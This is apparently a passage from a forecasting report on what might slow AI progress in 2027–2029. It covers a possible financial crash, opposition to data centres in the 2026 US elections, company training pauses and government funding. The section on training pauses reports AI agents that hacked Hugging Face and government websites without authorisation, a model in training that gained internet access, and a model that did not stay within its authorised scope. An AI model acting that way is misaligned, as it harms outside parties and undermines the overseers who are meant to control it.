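A crash could also move the research to companies that don't need outside money. The second AI winter is good evidence for this, because some of the best work then came from Bell Labs and IBM, which could pay for research out of other businesses. Google is in a similar position now, with its own chips and a large advertising income. Some consolidation may already be under way. Waters (2026), in *The Pump Before the Dump*, cites a CNBC report that Microsoft was cutting the number of neoclouds it rents from and building more of its own capacity. Research can also move abroad, as it did after Lighthill's report. An analyst quoted in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* thinks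 China is less exposed to an AI crash because it focuses more on using AI in industry than on frontier models.

But rich companies do not have to spend their money on reaching the threshold. After a crash, shareholders might prefer Google to improve its existing products, and a company with fewer rivals has less reason to hurry.

Newcomers' best hope is that a crash would leave behind cheap compute and unemployed specialists. After the dot-com crash, new internet companies paid far less to use fibre than its first owners had spent on it. The Bulletin cites Mihir Kshirsagar, a technology-policy specialist at Princeton University, who doubts that this would happen again. Cheap three-year-old chips would not help a newcomer catch up with a giant that can afford the latest ones.

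Kshirsagar is probably right about the frontier, but cheap chips would help with smaller experiments. According to IT之家's *降幅约 20%~35%：报告称马斯克 SpaceX 降价出租 AI 算力*, SpaceX cut its short-term rent for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in November from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, and offered some capacity for early 2027 at about $5. Renting a thousand chips for a month costs about $11 million at $15 an hour and less than $4 million at $5. Developers with plenty of cash would benefit most. Anthropic can leave its SpaceX contracts in 2027, so if rents stayed low it could replace that compute for less, and the chips' owners and their lenders would bear the losses.

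### A technology that does its own research

None of the earlier technologies did the research that improved them. Railways carried coal and iron for new lines, but people designed the locomotives. When the money ran out, those people kept their skills, and some could go on working for very little. AI systems that do research need chips to run at all. A company that loses a third of its compute has to run fewer of these systems, fewer experiments or both, so a crash could slow automated research more than it slowed human research after 1987.

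However, the number of rails and cables did not grow after the builders left, whereas better software lets the remaining chips run more AI researchers, and those researchers can improve the software further. Cunningham and colleagues' calibration suggests that this feedback was still too weak in September 2026 to keep progress accelerating.

The railways and the AI winters are therefore a better guide to a crash in 2027, when people would probably still be directing most of the research, than to one in 2029. By Anthropic's count, AI led about a quarter of the company's research in August 2026. If that share keeps rising, these precedents will be less reliable the later a crash comes.

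## Opposition to data centres and the US elections of November 2026

To build and run a data centre, a developer usually has to persuade a town or county to accept the site, obtain environmental permits from the state, and wait for the grid operator to connect it. Opponents can try to stop a project at each step, and if they succeed often enough, AI companies will have less compute than they could afford.

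### From complaints to refused permits

Most complaints are about electricity bills, water and noise. American Journal News's *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026) mentions residents who hear a constant low hum, like an air conditioner's. Texas ranchers worried about their dwindling water supplies, according to the Associated Press's *AI Data Centers Took a Beating* (2026).

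Some voters object that a finished data centre employs few people. Oracle representatives have promised 1,000 long-term jobs at the Abilene campus, but *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) cites a Texas Tribune figure of about 100 people to run it. Some voters also see data centres as the visible part of a technology that may take their jobs. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) quotes Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who now runs an AI safety group, on voters' "fear" and "angst" about losing their livelihoods.

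American Journal News has counted hundreds of municipalities that have banned data-centre development. On 3 November 2026, 44 municipalities voted on another 47 measures. The Associated Press reported that restrictions passed in 44 of the 45 contests with complete counts. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than 1,000 people, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026).

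Most of the local measures were in small places. Slade, Stockton and colleagues, in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, count 265,967 votes on them, or roughly 6,000 per measure, with 77% in favour of restrictions. Opponents had probably already organised in these places, so the results are weak evidence of how an average town would vote.

Local governments can't always refuse a project. Collins explains in *Abbott puts the brakes on data center permits* that Texas counties generally can't zone land as cities can. In Caldwell County, where one developer plans a campus of more than 4 GW, residents have to rely on the state's environmental agency. This moves the dispute to state governments, which can stop hundreds of projects at once. New York's legislature is considering the first statewide ban.

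Projects worth more than $260 billion were cancelled after local opposition. Their total capacity is hard to estimate because some announced prices include the chips and others don't. It would be about 5 GW at an assumed $50 billion per gigawatt with chips, or about 22 GW at an assumed $12 billion per gigawatt without them.

For comparison, Life:Powered's *Data Centers Can Lower Your Electric Bill* cites an estimate that Texas has 3.4 GW of data centres in operation, 4.7 GW under construction and nearly 29 GW planned. Opponents have therefore probably stopped at least as much capacity as Texas is building. But most of the capacity they stopped was only planned, and some of it would never have been built anyway.

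### What voters dislike and what decides their vote

The table shows how widespread the opposition is. Two of the polls come from CNA's *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor’s race*.

| Poll | Who answered | Question, in brief | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, March | Americans | Opinion of data centres | 70% disapproved | Slade and colleagues |
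| Pew Research Center | Adults | A new data centre in their area | 60% would not be comfortable | FOX 2 Detroit |
| Ohio Northern University, October | Ohio adults | Construction in their community | 55% opposed | FOX 2 Detroit |
| University of Houston, October | Likely Texas voters | Limits on the number built in Texas | 79% in favour | CNA |
| Reuters/Ipsos, election week | Registered voters | Limiting construction of data centres for AI | 42% called it very important or their most important issue | CNA |
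| NBC News exit poll, November | Voters | A new data centre in their community | 76% opposed | Nazzaro and Frazin |
| ABC News, autumn | Americans | More data centres in the US; in their community | 66% opposed; 72% opposed | American Journal News |

The rise from 70% in March to 76% in November isn't a reliable trend because the pollsters asked different groups different questions. The ABC News poll is more informative because respondents gave their views on data centres both in the country and in their own community. Its two results are only six points apart, so most opponents don't simply want the data centres to go somewhere else.

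In the NBC exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI itself would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

Far fewer people vote on the issue. In the exit poll, 23% called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a major factor. The Associated Press found that government corruption and the cost of living mattered to many more voters. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology policy group Chamber of Progress, told Nazzaro and Frazin that the election was a referendum on President Trump and the economy, and that calling it a data-centre election was "wish-casting".

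Still, an issue that sways few voters can decide a close race. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat by 50% to 45.1% after calling his Republican opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" in an advertisement. Husted would have drawn level if about 2.5% of voters had switched to him. That is about one in nine of the voters who considered data centres crucial, if their share in Ohio matched the national 23%. Nobody has shown that the issue decided the race, but politicians are likely to act as if it might have.

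### The Texas pause

Texas is the best test of what opposition can do, because so much is being built there and because its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, tried to stop it after welcoming the industry. Abbott had called the state "the epicenter of AI development". According to Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026), he then ordered a review in June 2026 of how data centres affected the grid and household bills. On 3 August he paused "Batch Zero", the first group of large electricity users that the state's grid operator, ERCOT, was due to consider together for connection. The pause was to last until ERCOT had audited the projects.

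According to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026), the August order could delay about 300 large data centres but didn't cover many others. On 21 September, Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres. This restriction was broader because even a data centre that generates all its own electricity from gas needs an air permit.

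Within days of the permit freeze, the agency mailed preliminary approvals for three gas-fired power projects meant to supply data centres, according to a report by two campaign groups that Kern cites. Abbott's press secretary said that no permits had been approved. KETR's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026) reports that after the groups complained, the agency shut down its electronic filing system and made applicants submit paper forms.

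On 3 November, Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had called his pause a pause "in name only". The agency resumed normal reviews on 16 November, eight weeks after the freeze began and more than three weeks before ERCOT was due to publish its audit. SpaceX appears to have received the first permit after that, for a $24 billion data centre.

ERCOT had requests for 474 GW of new connections, more than five times the highest demand its grid has ever met, and data centres accounted for about 90% of the total. But the chair of the Texas utility commission has said that much of this demand will never arrive. Developers often apply in several places for one project. Cushman & Wakefield counts about 34 GW of Texas data centres as planned or under construction, or 8% of what data centres have requested. So a pause on the whole queue would affect much less real demand than 474 GW.

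Hinojosa takes office on 19 January 2027 and has promised to freeze all approvals until the legislature passes protections for communities. The length of the freeze will depend on negotiations with lawmakers and the extent of her legal powers, according to Infobae's *Texas mantendrá congelados los nuevos centros de datos* (2026). She has said she doesn't think she can stop projects already approved, according to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*.

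Lawmakers may give her a reason to end the freeze fairly soon. A majority of the Texas Senate has signed on to SB 338, a bill that would set rules on cooling, water reporting, grid use and tax breaks from 1 September 2027.

### The November results

Democrats won both houses of Congress. According to American Journal News, which favours Democrats, they had flipped 44 House seats and nine Senate seats by 19 November and will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They also took the governorships of Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa from Republicans.

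Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security consultancy 10a Labs, found that 32 of the 34 winners in the governors' races called when it counted supported stronger regulation of data centres, and 12 supported a ban or moratorium. Slade and colleagues, who write for an advocacy outlet, count only six governors in favour of a moratorium, so it is unclear how firm some of these positions are. They also found at least 47 winning candidates for Congress who campaigned for a federal moratorium, 17 of whom flipped their seats.

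Data centres were most prominent as an issue in the Texas governor's race and Ohio's Senate race. James Talarico won a Senate seat in Texas after promising to end the state's sales-tax exemption for data centres. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, cites a projection that the exemption will cost nearly $3.3 billion.

Michigan's new senator, Abdul El-Sayed, went furthest by campaigning for a federal moratorium on new data centres and a ban on recursive self-improvement (Legum, 2026, *Will the new Congress stand up to Big Tech?*). Such a ban would restrict the research directly, even if compute remained plentiful.

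Pressure came from both parties. In Wisconsin, the Democrat David Crowley opposed a moratorium on data centres until his Republican opponent attacked him over the issue. He then supported one and won. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centres, with Democrats spending over three times as much as Republicans.

### What the AI industry's money achieved

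AI money went to both sides of the debate over AI regulation, mostly through *super PACs*, committees that can spend unlimited sums on an election as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, spent at least $54 million. Its backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which wants stricter rules and has money from Anthropic, spent more than $63 million.

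Leading the Future seems to have done better than Public First, with 41 of its 48 candidates for Congress winning, compared with 10 of 17. But it had backed many candidates in safe seats. An analysis by The Intercept, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

The industry's clearest success came in June, when Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law, lost a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future had spent $8 million to help defeat him, and Public First had spent $15 million supporting him. But the victory also mobilised AI safety advocates, and Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation after protests from OpenAI employees.

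A closely linked super PAC spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024, but she lost. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) also reports that Elon Musk spent roughly $224 million in Texas, where Republicans lost nearly every statewide race.

Winning candidates don't always do what their backers hope. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's incoming governor, who then publicly supported state AI regulation. The group may still get what it most wants from Congress, because blocking a bill is much easier than passing one.

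### What the new Congress can do

Democrats take control on 3 January 2027. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so Democrats will need votes from at least four Republicans. Trump opposes mandatory federal limits on AI and can veto them. Overriding a veto would take two thirds of both houses, including at least 11 Republican senators. His term ends in January 2029, so binding federal limits are unlikely before the end of 2028, the date in Clark's forecast.

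Democrats have several bills in mind. Chuck Schumer, the likely Senate majority leader, wants to deal with the effect of data centres on electricity bills. Representative Lori Trahan plans a bill that would require independent experts to test leading models, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Giants Could Face A Regulatory Reckoning As US Democrats Take Congress* (2026). But the House leadership's first priorities are healthcare and the war with Iran, according to ABC News' *House Democrats will start their majority focused on boosting healthcare* (2026).

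From January, Democratic committee chairs can investigate and issue subpoenas without the president's agreement. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) is a running list of the inquiries that members have promised. One is an investigation of Nvidia that Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, says will be "swift, thorough and wide-ranging". Representative Greg Casar wants AI executives to testify under oath. Hearings could show the public how much AI research AI is already doing, but they can't stop a data centre. Congress can also attach conditions to spending bills that the president needs, although he could veto those too.

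### How much delay, and when

Like a refused loan, a refused permit reduces compute only after the one to two years it takes to build a large data centre. A refusal in January 2027 would therefore mostly affect 2028 and early 2029. At its recent pace, Anthropic could release one or two more generations of models before a refusal affected its compute. It released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Claude Opus 5.5 ten months later.

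Data centres with permits can keep growing in the meantime. Finishing what is under construction would raise Texas's capacity from 3.4 to 8.1 GW. The main exception is a pause on grid connections, such as Abbott's, which could leave a finished building without power. Opposition is therefore unlikely to limit compute much before 2028.

After that, the size of the delay depends on how long the freezes last and how many states adopt them. If Hinojosa freezes approvals from her first day until SB 338 takes effect, the freeze will last about seven and a half months. A project caught by Abbott's pause in August 2026 and then by hers could lose up to 13 months. If lawmakers pass nothing by the end of May, Hinojosa would have to call a special session, give up the freeze or keep it for much longer, because the next regular session isn't until January 2029.

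The table estimates how such freezes would affect the country's total compute. It assumes that compute would otherwise grow 2.5-fold in 2028, in line with recent growth, and that opposition delays part of that year's new compute until 2029.

| Share of 2028's new compute held up | Compute at the end of 2028, if the end of 2027 is 1 | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | none |
| 15% | 2.3 | about 1 month |
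| 25% | 2.1 | about 2 months |
| 50% | 1.75 | about 5 months |
| All | 1.0 | 12 months |

If Texas were going to supply 30% of the new compute and a freeze held up half of it, 15% of the country's new compute would be affected, which would put the country about a month behind (the 15% row). Many large states would have to act to cause a five-month delay. Even then, research would slow by less than five months, because researchers would keep improving algorithms. The delay would grow, though, if the freezes continued into 2029.

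The selloff of AI debt could also delay projects due in 2028. These delays would partly overlap with delays over permits, since a project without a permit doesn't need a loan. But each problem makes the other worse, because lenders will charge more for a site that may never get its permit, and a developer short of money has less to offer the neighbours.

### Ways around the opposition

Developers can move to friendlier states. Morgan Stanley expects new rules to divide the country into areas that are open to data centres and areas that aren't. The Associated Press found more support in Wyoming, West Virginia, Louisiana and Mississippi. The Trump administration is also offering federal land, partly to get around state and local opposition, and Democrats have introduced bills to stop it. Moving takes time, though, because developers have to find land and power and get new permits. A company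 that builds abroad also depends on another government's permission. Musk responded to the election by saying that data centres in space were "looking pretty appealing".

Developers can also generate their own power. Kern finds that the Texas projects going ahead tend to have their own supply and a committed customer. For example, Chevron is building a power plant for Microsoft without a grid connection. This avoids the queue to connect to the grid and weakens the complaint about household bills. But gas turbines pollute the air, which gives neighbours another reason to object, and they need another permit, which the state can withhold.

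Paying communities may work better. Oracle's representatives say Abilene will collect about $30 million a year from its campus even after a tax break. Developers can afford to pay far more, since even $300 million a year would be little more than 1% of the $24 billion cost of SpaceX's project. Companies could also meet many of Hinojosa's demands by spending money, because she would make them hire union workers and pay for the electrical infrastructure they need.

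She also wants to limit confidentiality agreements, which developers seem less willing to give up. ERCOT asked more than 400 projects for permission to publish their energy use, water use, noise levels and locations. By 3 December only six were open to it, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

Opposition may fade if bills fall. Alabama Power has applied to cut its rates by $160 million in 2027, or about $100 per customer, mainly because it expects more revenue from data centres. Life:Powered, which favours gas, coal and nuclear power, says a grid has large fixed costs, so households pay less when a big new customer pays its share of them. It cites a study in which doubling data-centre capacity lowered household electricity prices by 3.5%.

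But in the competitive part of the Texas market, household prices rose from 12.7 to 16.7 cents per kilowatt-hour between 2021 and 2024. A 3.5% cut would lower the 2024 price by only about 0.6 cents. Life:Powered blames the increase on wind and solar power rather than data centres, but voters who see a higher bill and a new data centre may still blame the data centre. Cheaper electricity also wouldn't settle the concerns about the environment or quality of life that 72% of respondents cited in the Gallup poll, and it would do even less for people who object to AI itself.

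## The training pauses of summer and autumn 2026

Between July and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some research because they were worried about safety. Neither had run out of money or lost a permit. Most of the pauses followed incidents in which AI agents had accessed computers without permission.

### The incidents and the regulators' response

In July, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* reports that Anthropic's Claude got into the systems of three real companies during a security test. On 20 September, an OpenAI model still in training gained limited internet access. AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic also hacked government websites in the US and Australia, according to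 a Euronews report cited in UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI had started a broad review after July and was looking much harder for such activity, so the number doesn't show that incidents were becoming more common.

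California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer-protection and competition law, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the attack probably didn't prompt it. The companies themselves decided on all the pauses described here.

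### What each company stopped

Developers train a large model in two main stages. In *pretraining*, the longest and most expensive stage, the model learns its basic abilities from a very large dataset. In *reinforcement learning*, it practises tasks and the training process rewards good results.

| Period in 2026 | Company | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
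| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | At least ten days |
| Summer | Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days |
| October | OpenAI | The planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
| From November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

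OpenAI paused development in August because of the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber risk in the company's own safety rules. Those rules committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level. Fortune describes the pause as the company's first over safety. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) points out that Anthropic dropped a similar commitment in February. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company's new security standards caused "great cost and delays". Many Astra workloads were still on hold on 18 August, but the largest run restarted ten days later.

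Anthropic announced its own summer pause on 31 August, in a post on its alignment and security work. It had also halted cyber evaluations run by outside parties.

OpenAI's September pause covered more of its work. The company resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Those models now train without internet access. In November OpenAI said that it requires evidence of safe behaviour throughout training, and that this slows its releases (summarised in ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*). Separately, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters.

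Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced the pretraining delay on 30 November and said no incident had caused it. The company wanted more confidence in the model's behaviour and better protection against its theft. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical staff from frontier work to safety projects. Amodei says the delay will last longer if the company isn't satisfied by January.

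Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders can't check this delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because the company's October prospectus mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Anthropic has also held back the general release of some newer models until it is better at detecting misuse. But it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November, so it still had new products to sell.

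### Who wants to slow down

Some of the pressure came from the companies' own staff. By 30 July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to slow AI development. Amodei signed it, as did several chief scientists. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the main criticisms of the letter, including that the signatories were naive about China and were asking the government to stop work that they could stop themselves.

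In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives in a race towards superintelligence. The letter and his resignation show that concern was widespread, but most of the signatories stayed in their jobs. A company would have far more trouble continuing if they left or refused to work on the next model.

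On 12 September, Amodei argued for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what misaligned agents might do. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei feared that similar but more capable agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within 6 to 12 months. He hoped a slowdown would give researchers "an extra year or two" to make AI safer before it reached critical levels of capability.

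He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same sort of access employees have, that AI companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to the first step.

Sam Altman agreed that the industry should "pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk supported the proposal but thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new abilities from the public. ETV Bharat reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and said Meta had already delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

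Governments were less receptive. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI development, as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

The companies have kept only part of their promises. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, which it said also supported its commitments under a voluntary White House accord. One of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six inside the company for four months. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but says the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says Anthropic hasn't provided full access either, partly because companies want to protect their trade secrets.

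### How much time the pauses cost

The table compares the pauses with the length of a model generation. A generation lasted roughly 13 months at OpenAI, from the release of GPT-5 to that of GPT-6 Astra, and ten months at Anthropic, from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 5.5.

| Work stopped | Days lost | Share of a generation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two training pauses | 25 | 6% |
| OpenAI's largest run, if the hold began on 20 July, plus the September pause | 50 | 13% |
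| Anthropic's pretraining | at least 42 | at least 14% |

OpenAI discovered its models' role in the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, so the middle row probably overstates the delay to its largest run.

These figures overstate the time lost to the research as a whole, because other work continued. While Anthropic waits to start pretraining, its researchers can keep improving their methods with smaller experiments, so the later run should produce a better model than the November run would have. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates the six-week delay will postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Amodei calls the same delay "very substantial", but he is comparing it with the lead one American company has over another, which is rarely more than a few months.

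Anthropic has also introduced a rule that could matter more. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make future models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes legally requiring all frontier companies to wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
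|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These are also Lifland's median estimates, and he stresses that they are very uncertain. They assume that the wait applies throughout the takeoff. The estimate for the longer wait also assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

A waiting period has more effect because it slows every research cycle. In the earlier example from Burtsev's model, where a gain doubled about every 10 months, adding 14 days to each six-month cycle would lengthen the doubling time to 11 months, and adding 90 days would lengthen it to about 15. The real effect would be smaller because older models could keep doing research during the wait.

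Safeguards also slow work after a pause ends. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used by the models it monitors. If OpenAI's total compute stayed the same, those models could do about a sixth less work. Over 13 months, they would lose the equivalent of about two months of work, more than twice the combined length of the two pauses.

### Who pays while training stops

AI companies keep paying for compute during a pause. Anthropic's committed payments come to about $8 billion over six weeks. If research kept its share of about two thirds of the compute budget, it would account for about $5.3 billion of that.

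Anthropic won't waste most of that money, because it can use the chips for safety research, smaller experiments or serving customers. If revenue stayed flat and Anthropic kept expanding, its money would last 2.9 years, and six weeks is about 4% of that.

OpenAI can afford delays less easily. At the $66 billion a year assumed earlier, it would burn about $4.5 billion in 25 days, or 15% of the $30 billion it was trying to raise in September. It would have spent most of that money anyway, but investors would have gotten more progress for it. Both companies still pay their suppliers during a pause, while shareholders and other investors bear the cost of slower research.

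A company that withholds a finished model loses sales, but it may still be able to use the model in its own research, which would then move towards the decisive threshold with less revenue to pay for it. Amodei has said that Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. The 14-day rule has roughly the opposite effect, because it delays research without stopping Anthropic from selling the new model.

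Investors haven't obviously punished Anthropic for slowing down. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning Amodei announced the delay, although index funds had to buy them that day.

### Whether competition or the next incident sets the pace

So far, competition seems to have kept the pauses short. OpenAI restarted training after 11 days in September, though that pause covered more work than the one in August. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a Freedom Bunker commentary hostile to Amodei's plan. A company that stops alone risks losing customers without making the world much safer. Anthropic itself made this argument earlier in 2026, according to a summary from Fudan University.

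Amodei still calls a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. Lifland thinks making AI safe enough would take many years of slowdown, much longer than that lead, and so would probably require an international agreement. If he is right, the voluntary pauses are too short to solve the safety problem, and AI companies could reach the decisive threshold before it is solved.

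AI's growing capability could instead erode support for it. A more capable agent can do more damage when something goes wrong, and a serious accident could turn customers, employees and lawmakers against AI companies at the same time. The events of 2026 provide some evidence for this. The Hugging Face attack contributed to OpenAI's first safety pause and was one of Amodei's two reasons for wanting to slow the whole industry. By November, Anthropic was delaying its next model without waiting for another incident.

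But neither company has yet lost much outside support because of the incidents. Anthropic completed the largest share sale in history four months after the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI's reported revenue grew through the summer. Short pauses may even help the companies keep that support if the pauses make another accident less likely. Regular pauses would be expensive, though. If OpenAI stopped all its research for 25 days every six months, 24 months of work would take about 28 months, and OpenAI would need money for the extra four.

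Anthropic's January decision will be an early test. If it starts pretraining on time while its rivals continue, that would suggest competition limits how long a company will wait. A longer delay would be stronger evidence of a real change if embedded evaluators confirmed it and Google or OpenAI also slowed down.

The next serious incident will be more informative. If the company responsible fixes the problem and resumes within a couple of weeks, and its customers stay, competition still determines the pace of development. If large customers cancel, lenders refuse new loans, or a court orders the company to stop, it will have lost support that it can't regain by fixing its software. A generation of much more capable models that caused no larger incidents would be evidence against the idea that capability erodes support.

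## Whether governments would replace private money

The companies chose to pause, and their investors stayed with them. If the investors left, few institutions other than governments could afford to fund the research. The US government could afford to fund one or two leading laboratories for several years. By early December 2026 it had given the industry looser rules and plenty of encouragement, but very little money.

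### What a Manhattan Project would pay for today

The usual comparisons are the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) puts each at 0.4% of US output in its most expensive year. Berg and Ho's Epoch AI article *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (2025) gives the same figure for the Manhattan Project, but 0.8% for the whole of NASA at Apollo's peak. The 0.8% looks a little high. By the Congressional Research Service's figures, Apollo took $3.0 billion of the $4.5 billion NASA received in 1966, so if Apollo cost 0.4% of output, NASA cost about 0.6%.

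The table applies these shares to US output of about $31.4 trillion in 2026.

| | Share of US output | Amount in 2026 | Compared with the four companies' plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | 0.4% | $125 billion | 17% |
| Apollo programme, peak year | 0.4% | $125 billion | 17% |
| All of NASA, 1966 | 0.6 to 0.8% | $190–250 billion | 26 to 35% |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, 2026 plans | 2.3% | $725 billion | 100% |

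A second Manhattan Project would therefore replace about a sixth of the $725 billion that four companies planned to spend in 2026. The whole lunar effort, which ran for more than a decade, would have cost $702 billion at the same share of economic output in 2019, according to Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo*. That is still less than the companies planned to spend in one year. In their peak years, the Manhattan Project took 1% of federal spending and Apollo took 2.2%. Replacing the companies' planned spending would take about 10%.

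But a state wouldn't have to pay for the whole industry. In the earlier case where Anthropic kept expanding while its revenue stayed flat, a budget on the scale of the Manhattan Project's would cover the whole shortfall for two years and about three quarters of it in the third, before counting Anthropic's own cash. Covering OpenAI's assumed losses of $66 billion a year would take about half of such a budget.

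### Pooling the chips

Berg and Ho estimated how large a training run the United States could carry out if the government pooled the country's AI chips and spent about $244 billion a year for three years. They set aside a fifth of the money for non-hardware costs, and assumed that chips would do 30% more work per dollar each year and would run for 100 days at 40% of their top speed. The result was 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. Another estimate, based on Nvidia's expected sales, gave about 3 × 10²⁹. They settled on 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027, which is about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4 and roughly two years ahead of the trend.

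Extra money accounts for little of this, because Berg and Ho expected American buyers to spend about $230 billion a year on the hardware anyway. Putting all the chips under one organisation would give its largest project four to five times as much compute, which equals about a year of growth at the usual fourfold annual rate.

If a crash stopped all purchases of new chips for two years, a government could restore about half of the leading project's lost growth by pooling existing chips, without paying for new data centres. Every other project would lose its chips, and the government would have to compensate the owners or fight them in court.

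The training run would need 7.4 GW of power, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought the government could get it with the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president put national defence orders ahead of other customers' orders. They assumed plenty of money and political support. They also warned that a war over Taiwan could cut off the chips, and that developers can't skip the smaller test runs that come before a very large one.

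### Guarantees, tax credits and contracts

A government *loan guarantee* is a promise to repay the lender if the borrower can't. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government could "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". She retracted this almost immediately and said OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure, according to Tangermann's *Trump Admin Says It’s Not Bailing Out the AI Industry*. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, answered that there would be "no federal bailout for AI" and that other companies would replace any that failed. Officials said they were not considering a backstop, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

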